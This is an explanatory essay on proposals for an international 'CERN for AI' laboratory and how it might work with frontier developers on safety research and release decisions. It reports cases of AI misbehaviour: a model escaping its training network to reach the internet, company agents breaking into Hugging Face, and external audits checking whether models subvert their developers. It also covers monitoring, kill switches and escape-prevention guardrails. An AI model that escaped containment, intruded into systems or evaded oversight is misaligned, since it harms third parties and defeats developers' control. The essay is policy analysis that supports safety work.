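# How an international AI laboratory would relate to private frontier developers in safety research and release decisions

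## What a joint laboratory would be, and how companies decide on releases now

"CERN for AI" is the usual name for a proposed international laboratory, with public backing, that would research advanced artificial intelligence. The name comes from the European physics laboratory near Geneva. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed one in 2017 and later came to favour a version devoted to AI safety. Governments, researchers and a few company leaders have since proposed their own versions. These differ widely, but all involve a joint laboratory, meaning a research body that several governments set up and at least partly pay for, with or without companies as partners.

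Private companies build today's strongest models. Those that train models at or near the highest level of capability are called frontier developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each of them decides for itself whether to release a new model, when, to whom and with what safeguards. The release decision also covers use by the company's own staff, because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. A joint laboratory would have to work with these companies, compete with them or take over their work, and its value for safety probably depends a good deal on which it does.

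Some company leaders like the idea, at least in the abstract. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would argue for a pause in work on bigger models if every other large AI company in the world were willing to pause too. According to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), Hassabis replied "I think so" and described a long-held hope that developers would collaborate scientifically as artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) came near. Chang's question assumed that the other companies would agree to pause, and getting them to agree is the hard part.

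### CERN and its missing competitors

Thousands of visiting physicists use CERN's particle accelerators, which include the Large Hadron Collider, the largest in the world. CERN was established by a treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which took effect in September 1954 with twelve European founding members. It now has 25 full members, plus associate and observer states and cooperation agreements with more than 50 countries, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 4* (2026). Its 2026 budget is about 1.5 billion Swiss francs.

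The member states run CERN through a council. Each state may send two delegates but has one vote, regardless of its size. Most decisions need a simple majority of the states voting, a new research programme needs two thirds of all members, and admitting a new member needs the agreement of all of them. States pay according to their national income, on a scale the council revises every three years, and a state that falls far enough behind on payments loses its vote unless the council excuses it. The council appoints the director-general, and neither the director-general nor the staff may take instructions from any government.

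Under the treaty CERN does research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and no work for military purposes, and it has to make its results generally available. It also has to cooperate with laboratories in the member states and, where it can, avoid duplicating their work. A European network of AI laboratories called Cairne has tried to pin down why all this worked. Its list, in Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, includes the treaty, money that outlasts any one government, a scientific and a political delegate from each country, and freedom from control by industry, which Cairne puts down to CERN taking only public funds. (The treaty is slightly looser on that last point. A director-general may accept gifts, provided the donors attach no conditions that conflict with CERN's purposes.)

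The comparison with AI fails when it comes to competitors, because CERN has none. No company builds colliders to sell their output. Physicists who need the highest collision energies have no alternative to CERN, and no company loses customers when CERN publishes a result. In AI, companies already own the most advanced systems and sell access to them. A laboratory that published everything it learned about training such systems would help every rival developer and anyone who wanted to misuse the method.

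Access is another difficulty. CERN builds the machines it experiments with, whereas an AI safety laboratory would mostly want to study models that belong to others. Chatham House, the London policy institute, has pointed out that the need for privileged access to these models strains the analogy with CERN. Governments could also withhold information. The CERN treaty lets a member state do so if it considers that sharing the information would harm its security. That exception hardly affects particle physics, but a country that is home to a frontier developer would have reason to use a similar one constantly.

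CERN's agreement with Mistral AI, a Paris developer, shows how much a laboratory's dealings with AI companies depend on what it can offer them. In October 2026 the two signed a statement of intent to build a model for collider physics called Flare, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. Mistral gets access to one of the world's largest scientific datasets. CERN holds about an exabyte (a million terabytes) of results from the Large Hadron Collider, which no company could produce for itself. A new AI laboratory would have nothing comparable to offer when it opened.

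### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

The fullest attempt to sort the proposals by purpose comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In its most general form, they wrote, such a body could simply supply computing power to any large AI research project. They then distinguished three more specific kinds:

- A "CERN for Frontier AI" would train leading models itself, aiming to do so safely and to spread the benefits widely.
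- A "CERN for AI for Good" would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy or medical research.
- A "CERN for AI Safety" would concentrate on understanding AI systems and controlling their behaviour.

A joint frontier laboratory would have to decide who could use its models. It could keep a model on its own servers and let businesses in the participating countries use it through an online interface, a form of structured access, which means that outsiders use a model only through controlled channels. It could also give the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to licensed companies or agencies in each country. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model, so Sastry and colleagues warned that every licensee would need extremely strong protection against theft. They would consider publishing the weights only when the risks looked low enough, perhaps after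 better models had overtaken the old one.

They also wrote that a CERN for AI could be "one of the most radical expansions of the power of international organizations" in history. In the worst case, an oppressive government might capture it. They saw no agreement on how to run such a body or how it could satisfy everyone with a stake in it. CERN gives each member state one vote, but a country with several frontier developers seems unlikely to accept the same vote as a country with none.

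In European politics, "CERN for AI" has taken on further meanings. The European Commission's scientific advisers backed EDIRAS, an institute of the public-goods kind for the use of AI in science. A Commission source told Science|Business that the most likely path was a pilot within the EU's existing research programme that might expand from 2028. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that Europe wanted to replicate CERN's success, and applied the phrase to "gigafactories", very large data centres. Switzerland, which hosts CERN, might be unable to take part. In Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*, a Commission spokeswoman said the reference to CERN was symbolic.

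The American research institute RAND reviewed this literature and found no consistent view of the form, function or purpose of a CERN for AI. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) reduces the visions to five organisational concepts and proposes to assess them with Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool for judging how much pressure an enterprise faces from existing rivals, new entrants, substitutes, suppliers and customers. The tool suits an AI laboratory because private AI companies could fall into almost all of these categories.

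Sorting joint laboratories by purpose, however, leaves out what happens to the companies. Two laboratories might both train frontier models, one as a rival to OpenAI and the other as a merger that includes it, with very different effects. For questions about safety research and release decisions, it is more useful to ask whether a joint laboratory would work alongside the frontier developers, compete with them, or replace them.

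A laboratory that works alongside the companies leaves them to build and sell models, and does research that they neglect or that needs to be done independently. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a laboratory of this kind, called the "AI Safety Project." It would bring together researchers and computing power for safety work and get access to models by agreement with their developers. Staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among those who proposed it, so at least some people inside the companies did not see it as a threat.

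The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wants Europe to build AI systems that people can trust. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* bases its proposal on the American agency ARPA, which gives programme managers money and wide freedom to pursue ambitious technical goals. It presents the laboratory partly as a remedy for Europe's weakness in technology. A public body with its own models would compete with the companies for researchers, chips and users, whether or not it sought a profit.

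Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, would go further and pool the resources of many countries and companies in a single civilian project. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he was enthusiastic about the general idea but not sure that it was the right overall plan. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that funds work on AI risk, has described a scheme that would centralise frontier training runs in one facility. A separate agency would monitor compliance, and only countries that committed to safe practices could import large numbers of AI chips. The strict form of this position requires exclusivity, a rule that only the joint laboratory may develop AI above some level of capability. Without such a rule, a joint project meant to replace the companies would become another competitor if even one large developer stayed out.

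### From training run to general release

All three kinds of laboratory would deal with the companies over release decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes that company's process, which has separate safeguards for research, internal deployment (use by staff) and external deployment. Other frontier developers have their own rules and terms, but follow a broadly similar sequence: internal tests, a check against the company's safety framework, use by staff, outside testing, limited release and general release. The steps overlap, and a model can go back to an earlier one.

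The company's own researchers first test the model for dangerous capabilities and try to judge how likely it is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; and loss of control over the model. Its estimates for harmful manipulation are still at an early stage. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, the evidence includes test results, outside research, expert advice and experience with models already in use.

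Companies used to test models after they were finished. This no longer works well, because a model can now cause trouble during training. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model that was still in training exploited a flaw in the network configuration and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's account. Eight days into the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward for success at tasks). Ideally, each would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that its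 current practice is less rigorous than that of those industries.

The company then compares the results with its safety framework, the published rules on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Outsiders can judge the company against these rules, but the company writes them and can change them. OpenAI drafted most of the original version of its main framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. By August 2026 it considered that text obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. Updating the rules seems right, since rules from 2023 could hardly have anticipated such models, but it also lets a company move a threshold just as its model reaches it.

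Next the model goes to staff, often well before the public hears of it. Employees may connect it to the internet and to the company's chat system, code and internal infrastructure, which makes this step riskier than the earlier confined tests. At this stage, OpenAI relies on the model's training, technical barriers and live monitoring. For research workloads, it also has a central "control room" that can cut off further output from a model within 35 seconds of a stop order.

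Staff use also tests a model, sometimes better than the official tests do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model able to work on a task for a long time failed in new ways when a limited group of employees began using it. The existing pre-deployment tests had not caught these failures. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. If some failures only show up in real work, a joint laboratory that sees a model for a few weeks in a test environment is likely to miss them.

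Outside testing varies a great deal in depth, and until recently outsiders mostly worked from a distance. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) that will work inside the company. Depending on the assessment, they can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will examine four claims:

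- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not bring out such subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. It can publish what employees tell the assessors in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The AI commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the four organisations well chosen but noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. These agreements give them less access. According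 to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI links the scheme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it agreed to independent assessment of its safety controls. The company still chose the assessors and agreed the scope with them, and nothing in the terms they have described gives an assessor a veto over a release.

OpenAI has an internal body with something like a veto over releases. The Safety and Security Committee of its controlling nonprofit can demand further safeguards or halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified during the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had many other times asked for more information before its final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, treats the testimony as limited evidence that the nonprofit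 is trying to do its job. That seems fair, since the two requests show that the committee uses its power, though asking for a delay is the mildest way to use it.

Limited release opens the model to selected customers or partners, and general release opens it to everyone. While the model runs on the company's servers, the company can watch how people use it, add safeguards and withdraw it. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run them on their own hardware. Mistral, for example, unveiled such a model in October 2026 and set its public release for October 27. The developer cannot recall the copies once the weights are released, so any outside influence has to come before then.

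### What the law requires

American state law mostly requires companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish their frameworks, report serious safety incidents within 15 days and respect whistleblower protections. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Under both laws, the company still sets its own thresholds and makes the release decision.

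The European Union's powers are stronger. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). It is less clear how far these powers apply before a model goes on sale. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers testing inside the companies (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). If they are right, the Commission's powers are strongest over the last two steps and much weaker over training and staff use, where several of the failures of 2026 occurred.

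Companies have adapted their documentation to these rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to show how the company's practices match the California law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but the company still bases its internal decisions on its Preparedness Framework. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, an Irish subsidiary is responsible for compliance in the EU and an American one in California.

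Governments can also sue after something goes wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, a few months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, called the break-in one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at the company.

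## The case for a joint safety laboratory alongside the companies

The least disruptive kind of joint laboratory would study safety alongside the companies. The case for it is mostly economic. Safety knowledge helps everyone, so each company has too little reason to pay for it, and governments can make up the shortfall by pooling money. A laboratory with no products to sell can also publish results that a developer would rather withhold.

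### Why companies may do too little safety research

Economists call something a public good if many people can use it at once and the provider cannot easily keep anyone out. A published method for detecting deception in AI models fits this description. Rivals that paid nothing can use it as much as the developer that funded it.

Suppose a safety method would cost $100 million to develop and would save each of five developers $30 million by preventing accidents. Together they would gain $150 million, so the work is worth doing. But no developer will spend $100 million to save $30 million, and each has a reason to wait for another to go first. People outside the companies would also benefit, say by $500 million, but no company counts that gain in its budget. In general, a worthwhile project is likely to go unfunded whenever b < C < nb + E, where C is the project's cost, b is the gain to each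 of n developers and E is the gain to outsiders.

The outside benefit E is large because many harms from AI fall on people who never bought the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI-generated intimate images made without consent, which cause psychological and social harm to the people depicted. Companies also have an incentive to spend too little on safety if customers cannot find out how safe a product is, as *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) pointed out. In addition, the costs of research come early, and its results spread to competitors. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), this probably leads to too little exploratory safety research.

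Most of the evidence that companies underinvest in safety research is theoretical. The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a game-theoretic model in which one company supplies a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. The supplier may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry or for society, because it does not receive the full value of what it spends. The competing firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. The model covers spending on product safety, so it supports the claim about research only indirectly.

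Companies may also do more than their commercial interests require. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that the values of staff and leaders can lead a company to do this, and that concern about large-scale AI risks was an important motive for founding all three companies then in the lead.

A company may also do safety research and not share it, because keeping a method to itself can give it an edge over its rivals. Secrecy is sometimes justified. According to the 2024 review, some work on resisting attacks is safer unpublished because attackers could learn from it, while research into the inner workings of models is relatively unproblematic to publish. A joint laboratory would therefore contribute most where publication is safe and most of the benefit goes to outsiders.

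### Pooling the money

In the example above, the five developers could solve the problem without government involvement. Each would pay $20 million and gain $30 million. If the project cost $400 million, however, they would lose money even if they split the cost, although the total benefit of $650 million would still justify the work. Public money matters most for research like this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls public grants essential, but also suggests a less common approach, which is to require AI companies by law to insure themselves through a mutual insurer that they own. This would in effect force them into a joint venture on safety research.

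The benefits of safety research cross borders. That is the reason for an international laboratory, but it also makes one hard to fund, because each government, like each company, can leave the cost to the others. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that a group of AI scientists meeting in Venice in 2024 called on the world to recognise AI safety as a global public good. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) drew on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to examine whether that framework helps. The climate comparison is not very encouraging, since countries have agreed on the problem for decades and still argue over who should pay.

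Governments and industry have already pooled money for safety research on a small scale. Britain's Alignment Project, which Canada joined as a partner (Government of Canada, 2025), offers researchers grants, computing power and access to venture capital. Its backers, which included Amazon Web Services as well as public bodies, had committed C$29 million by the time Canada joined, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. Canada's share was C$1 million. Zico Kolter of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is one of the project's advisers. A joint laboratory would require more from governments and companies, because it would also need its own engineers and equipment and would have to deal with the developers.

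### Publishing what companies would rather not

A company that reports a serious flaw in its own model risks losing customers and attracting regulators' attention. If it reports one in a rival's model, people have good reason to doubt its motives. A laboratory with no products avoids both problems. Chatham House adds that such a body could obtain models from several companies and compare their safety, biases and robustness, which no developer could do alone. It also sees an advantage in CERN's legal form. CERN's treaty gives it privileges and immunities, and its member states fund it directly, so it is better protected from political pressure than a national laboratory. That protection could matter a good deal to an AI laboratory that had to criticise a developer from one of the countries that fund it most.

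Companies do publish embarrassing findings, such as OpenAI's account of the failures that its pre-deployment tests missed. But OpenAI chose what to report, and outsiders cannot tell how much companies leave out.

A laboratory without products may still depend on the companies for access to their models. A developer could refuse to renew an agreement after a harsh report, or insist on removing confidential material, as OpenAI can with its current outside assessors. Chatham House doubts that developers' voluntary promises of access will mean much without legal requirements. The case for an independent publisher is strong for models that anyone can buy access to, but weaker for those a company has not yet released.

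### The AI Safety Project and the Frontier AI Collaborative

The AI Safety Project of Ho and colleagues is the most developed version of this laboratory. They modelled it on CERN and on ITER, the international effort to build an experimental fusion reactor. Besides a great deal of computing power and negotiated access to models, it would have engineers who could run large experiments. Its researchers would work on:

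- recognising dangerous capabilities and unreliable behaviour;
- training methods that reduce them;
- safe ways to deploy models, including security, monitoring and responses to accidents.

Ho and colleagues expected the governments and companies most concerned about AI risk to start the Project, together with civil society groups, so it would not have to be an intergovernmental body like CERN. They wanted wide membership in the long run, so that developers around the world would recognise and use its research. The Project would publish whatever mattered for safety. Members could own its other commercially valuable inventions collectively or license them cheaply, which would give countries a reason to join. Companies might worry, however, that a safety laboratory with a stock of useful AI inventions would compete with them.

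Company researchers could hold dual appointments with their employer and the Project, or serve as advisers. Ho and colleagues suggested this because they feared that the Project might draw safety researchers away from the companies building frontier models. Researchers with both jobs would know which problems the newest models cause, but they would also know their employer's secrets while working beside people from rival companies. The Project would therefore have to keep some information separate internally and review results before publication.

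Different kinds of safety research need different levels of access to a model. Ho and colleagues wrote that researchers can develop tests and simulate attacks through an API, the online interface through which customers' software uses a model. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a model do, requires access to the weights. It may not require the weights of the latest model, which a company most wants to protect.

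Their Frontier AI Collaborative is instead meant to spread the benefits of advanced AI. A partnership between governments and companies would buy access to frontier technology, or pay developers to create suitable versions, and distribute it to countries that the market serves badly. A commercial model may handle a country's languages poorly or cost too much there, and its developer may restrict access to stop others from imitating the model. One precedent is Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for low-income countries.

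For a frontier developer, the Collaborative would mainly be a large customer. Ho and colleagues also considered more ambitious uses, in which governments could offer access as a reward to countries that accepted rules on AI, and experts could use the technology to find security flaws in critical infrastructure or to study threats before similar systems became common. Those uses call for very capable models, and Ho and colleagues were unsure whether the Collaborative could share them widely without also spreading their dangerous capabilities. They also doubted that access alone would do much for countries that lack the education and infrastructure to use it.

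### Benchmarks, auditing tools and datasets

Chatham House gives a more modest and perhaps more persuasive list of things private companies might undersupply: benchmarks for model robustness, tools for auditing models, and datasets for detecting harmful bias.

A common benchmark lets a regulator or buyer compare models from different companies, which is difficult when each company designs its own tests. Auditing tools help outsiders check a company's claims, so a company that builds good ones is largely helping its critics. A bias dataset that covers many languages and countries is expensive to collect, and the people it protects may never become the company's customers. Much of the value of all three comes from sharing them, which makes them better examples of public goods than safety research in general.

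Benchmarks need steady funding because once a model has trained on a benchmark's questions, a high score means little and somebody has to write new ones. A permanent laboratory could do this routinely, while a university group would have to find another grant.

Chatham House wants the laboratory to take a broad view of safety, with advice from a representative sample of humanity as well as from experts. But it warns that technical work would address only some of the risks. Some harms appear only when people use a model for a particular purpose, and a central laboratory might not detect them.

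### LawZero

The nearest existing case is LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of Ho's co-authors. Bengio launched it in June 2025 in response to signs of deception and self-preservation in frontier models, according to BetaKit. It grew out of Mila, a Québec research institute that he also founded, and chose a nonprofit structure to protect its work from market and government pressure.

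LawZero began with donors' money, about US$30 million according to The Logic. It then announced a Gates Foundation grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms (LawZero, 2025), work close to the first item on Chatham House's list. In July 2026 it received computing resources from NVIDIA, whose chips the frontier developers also use.

In September, LawZero (2026) announced a much larger commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. Canada is providing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, a Polish news report whose exchange rate puts the total slightly above C$300 million. LawZero wanted insulation from governments but now gets most of its known funding from two of them. This is not necessarily a problem, but it makes the terms of the funding important.

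LawZero is international in its funding and research team, and it will open an office in Berlin. Former prime ministers of New Zealand and Sweden help oversee or advise it. In other respects it is a Canadian organisation with foreign support. It has an independent board rather than a council of member states like CERN's, and the announcement describes no way for a third country to join. Its dedicated computing infrastructure will be in Canada, with Canadian partners. Evan Solomon, the Canadian AI minister, promised AI built "on Canadian terms", and Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, spoke of strengthening technological sovereignty. Neither country is the home state of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the announcement mentions no agreement with them about access to models.

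LawZero's main project, Scientist AI, is meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The paper proposes using it for scientific research, for building more advanced AI safely, and as a guardrail that checks other AI systems' actions before they take them. The guardrail is the most relevant use here because it would work alongside the companies' own models.

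*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scientist AI might work. Language models normally learn by imitating text, much of it written by people with their own aims. Scientist AI would first separate what people claim from what is true. If a drug company writes that its product is safe, the training data records that the company made this claim, and the system has to estimate separately whether it is true. Training then pushes the system's answers towards the probabilities the evidence supports. It never rewards an answer for what happens after somebody acts on it, so the system should have no direct incentive to influence events.

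To act as a guardrail, the system estimates the probability of a specified harm with and without a proposed action. It converts each probability p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and blocks the action if the difference exceeds a set threshold. Suppose the risk of harm is 0.1% without the action and 2% with it. The difference in log-odds is about 3, so a threshold of 2 would block the action.

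Bengio, Richardson and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that these patterns are rare and that nothing in training directly favours them. The proof does not cover deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. For the step that separates claims from facts, they list requirements but do not give a finished algorithm. LawZero therefore has a formal argument for its design, but the paper does not supply a guardrail that a developer could install today.

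LawZero does not intend to leave advanced AI entirely to the companies. Bengio talks of "alternative models people can genuinely trust", and a successful Scientist AI could compete with commercial systems in scientific research. For now, though, LawZero is closer to a safety laboratory than to a public rival.

### Dividing up one safety problem

Suppose a joint laboratory and a frontier developer wanted to stop AI agents from escaping their test environments, as the OpenAI research model did in September 2026. The laboratory would first build simulated networks with deliberate flaws, keeping some secret so that no developer could train a model to pass those tests. The developer would contribute records of real incidents and enough detail about its own systems to make the simulations realistic.

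The laboratory could run these tests through an API on models that are on sale. For an unreleased model, it would need the developer's agreement. To find out why agents try to escape, its researchers could use the weights of an older model to look for internal patterns that appear just before an attempt. The developer would then look for the same patterns in its newest model, whose weights would never leave the company. A researcher with a dual appointment would be especially useful for this step.

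Next, the laboratory would train a guardrail and publish how often it missed dangerous actions and how often it blocked harmless ones. The developer would have to build the guardrail into its own software, so that an agent could not, for example, open a network connection before the guardrail had checked the request. The developer would probably set the threshold for blocking an action. A stricter threshold would stop more dangerous actions but interrupt more useful work. The laboratory could recommend a threshold, but could not require it without legal or contractual power.

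If the agents kept trying to escape, the developer would have to change how it trained them, since it alone controls the training. The laboratory would then repeat the secret tests on every participating developer's models and publish the scores side by side. Each developer would still decide whether to release a model that scored badly.

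## The case for a public laboratory that builds its own frontier models

A public laboratory that built its own models, instead of only testing companies' models, would make at least some release decisions itself. Supporters also hope to depend less on a few foreign companies, gain influence over how the world governs AI, and let researchers design models without commercial pressure. European governments have begun to act on the idea, though on a much smaller scale than its supporters wanted.

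### Less dependence on foreign companies

A European hospital that wants the strongest AI usually has to get it from an American or Chinese developer. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* lists three dangers of relying on such suppliers: data theft, restrictions on service and unfavourable terms of trade. Restrictions have become a prominent political worry. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026), von der Leyen complained at a summit in Paris in December 2026 that the United States and China had both limited access to advanced technologies over the past year.

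Private European developers solve only part of this problem, because foreign companies can buy them. In April 2026 the Canadian company Cohere acquired Aleph Alpha, one of Germany's best-known AI developers. AI Central's newsletter article *Sovereign Compute* argues that investors in such companies expect to sell eventually, and that official commitments to sovereignty give governments no way to stop them. Nobody could buy a publicly owned laboratory without the consent of the states that owned it. But a government could also block a foreign takeover, or hold a share with veto rights in a private developer. The Aleph Alpha case therefore supports some public control over developers, and only indirectly supports a public laboratory.

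A European laboratory would also depend on foreign chips. Critics have raised this about the EU's planned gigafactories, and a senior Commission official conceded that American suppliers such as Nvidia are "omnipresent", according to Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro*, a Romanian news report. Still, depending on foreign chips is less dangerous than depending on a hosted model, because a developer can cut off access in minutes, while installed chips keep working. An export ban would stop a European laboratory from expanding, but a hospital could keep using the laboratory's existing model.

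CFG adds an economic argument. European businesses lag 40% to 70% behind American ones in adopting AI, and CFG thinks a lack of trusted, European-built systems is one reason. It cites a finding by the consultancy Deloitte that organisations that consider AI results reliable are 24% more likely to adopt the technology. This is weak evidence for building models in Europe, because the finding concerns reliability rather than origin, and a manufacturer would probably trust a reliable American model more than a mediocre European one.

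### Influence over the rules

CFG also expects European leaders to struggle to shape AI if Europe builds little of it, because an industry based mostly elsewhere is hard to oversee. The Commission can shut foreign developers out of the European market, but the developers know that doing so would hurt Europeans who rely on their models.

A public model could make the threat of a ban more credible by lowering the ban's cost. Suppose a foreign model is worth €10 billion a year to its European users, and the Commission wants to bar it until the developer adds a safeguard. Without a substitute, the ban would cost Europe €10 billion a year. If a public model could provide 70% of that value, the ban would cost €3 billion a year. In general, the cost is (1 − s)V, where V is the value of the foreign model and s is the share of V that a substitute would provide.

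A public model could substitute for a private one without being the best available, but it would have to do the same kind of work, and the laboratory would need enough chips to serve everyone who switched. A rival company's model could also be a substitute, so a public model would matter most if all the leading companies refused the same safeguard, or if their home state cut off access to all of them at once.

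Building models would also give governments knowledge they could not easily get by testing other developers' models. Engineers who have managed large training runs can judge whether a proposed safeguard is as slow or expensive as a developer claims. If the laboratory had trained a model with that safeguard, it could publish how much time and money the safeguard took. For many safeguards, a model somewhat behind the frontier would probably be good enough, though it would be less useful for studying failures that only the most capable models show.

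### Design without commercial pressure

A company that delays a model may lose customers to a competitor and then struggle to raise money for its next model. CFG describes this as pressure to "release or perish", and argues that a non-profit laboratory could put groundbreaking research ahead of quick gains in capability. Such a laboratory could try methods that might take years to produce anything useful, and could hold back a finished model for six months of further tests without having to explain the lost revenue to investors.

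CFG wants the laboratory to use this freedom to build models that are interpretable (people can understand how they reach their answers), technically robust and designed to keep people in control. These are sensible aims for a public body, and a safety laboratory would share some of them. But the public laboratory's researchers could build these properties into a large model from the start, while researchers at a separate safety laboratory would have to persuade a company to change its training methods.

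Non-profit status may not protect the laboratory's work for long. Under the plan that CFG endorsed, the laboratory would develop promising ventures until "private capital can take over". Each new company would have investors and competitors like any other, so the laboratory would need to decide before the handover which safeguards the company had to keep.

Politicians can also put pressure on a laboratory. At the Paris AI summit, French President Emmanuel Macron said "we can win this race and we want to win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News. A government that has said it wants to win will want impressive results, ideally by the next election. Long-term funding and an independent director would help the laboratory resist this pressure, as they do at CERN. Even so, a careful public laboratory might make its commercial rivals hurry, which would undo some of the benefit.

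### A €30 billion blueprint

CFG estimated that its version of a CERN for AI would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, or €10–12 billion a year. That is a lot of public money but not much by the industry's standards. Microsoft alone said it would spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025.

The EU, the member countries and selected private partners would provide the core funding. The laboratory would also raise money from companies for particular research programmes, license its technology and rent out computing power. Licensing implies that it would own at least some of its inventions and that companies would pay for the right to turn them into products. CFG wants companies closely involved from the start because Europe has often done good research and then failed to sell the results.

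The member countries would keep ultimate control. They would initially be the states of the EU and the European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. A board of their representatives would guard the laboratory's mission. Two independent expert boards would advise it, one on whether the work still served that mission and the other on scaling and deployment. The second would presumably have a say in releases, but the governments could overrule it.

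CFG proposes to set the laboratory up as a Joint Undertaking, a legal form for research partnerships under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared public supercomputers, has the same form. The laboratory would give some of the work to outside universities and companies, while in-house teams would handle research that needed tight security. CFG wants the laboratory to be useful to the European economy from the beginning and eventually capable of working responsibly on the world's most advanced systems, but does not expect it to reach the frontier immediately.

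The aircraft maker Airbus is another precedent, and a 2025 policy brief called for an "Airbus for AI". Airbus began in 1970 as a partnership between French and German manufacturers, which Spanish and British companies later joined. Governments lent money to develop new aircraft and expected repayment from sales, while the manufacturers owned the partnership and divided the work among themselves.

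An AI laboratory organised like the early Airbus would belong to European technology companies and would sell its models. Governments might get their money back, which they probably would not under CFG's plan. But the owners would have the usual commercial reasons to release models early, so this arrangement would help independence more than safety. Its backers would also need patience, because Airbus did not deliver more aircraft in a year than Boeing until 2003, and AI models go out of date much faster than aircraft.

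### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). It pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). EFAI probably grew out of the Frontier AI Initiative, which CFG had welcomed and which France, Germany and the Commission had planned to launch in early 2026. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that one of EFAI's aims is to rely less on American and Chinese providers.

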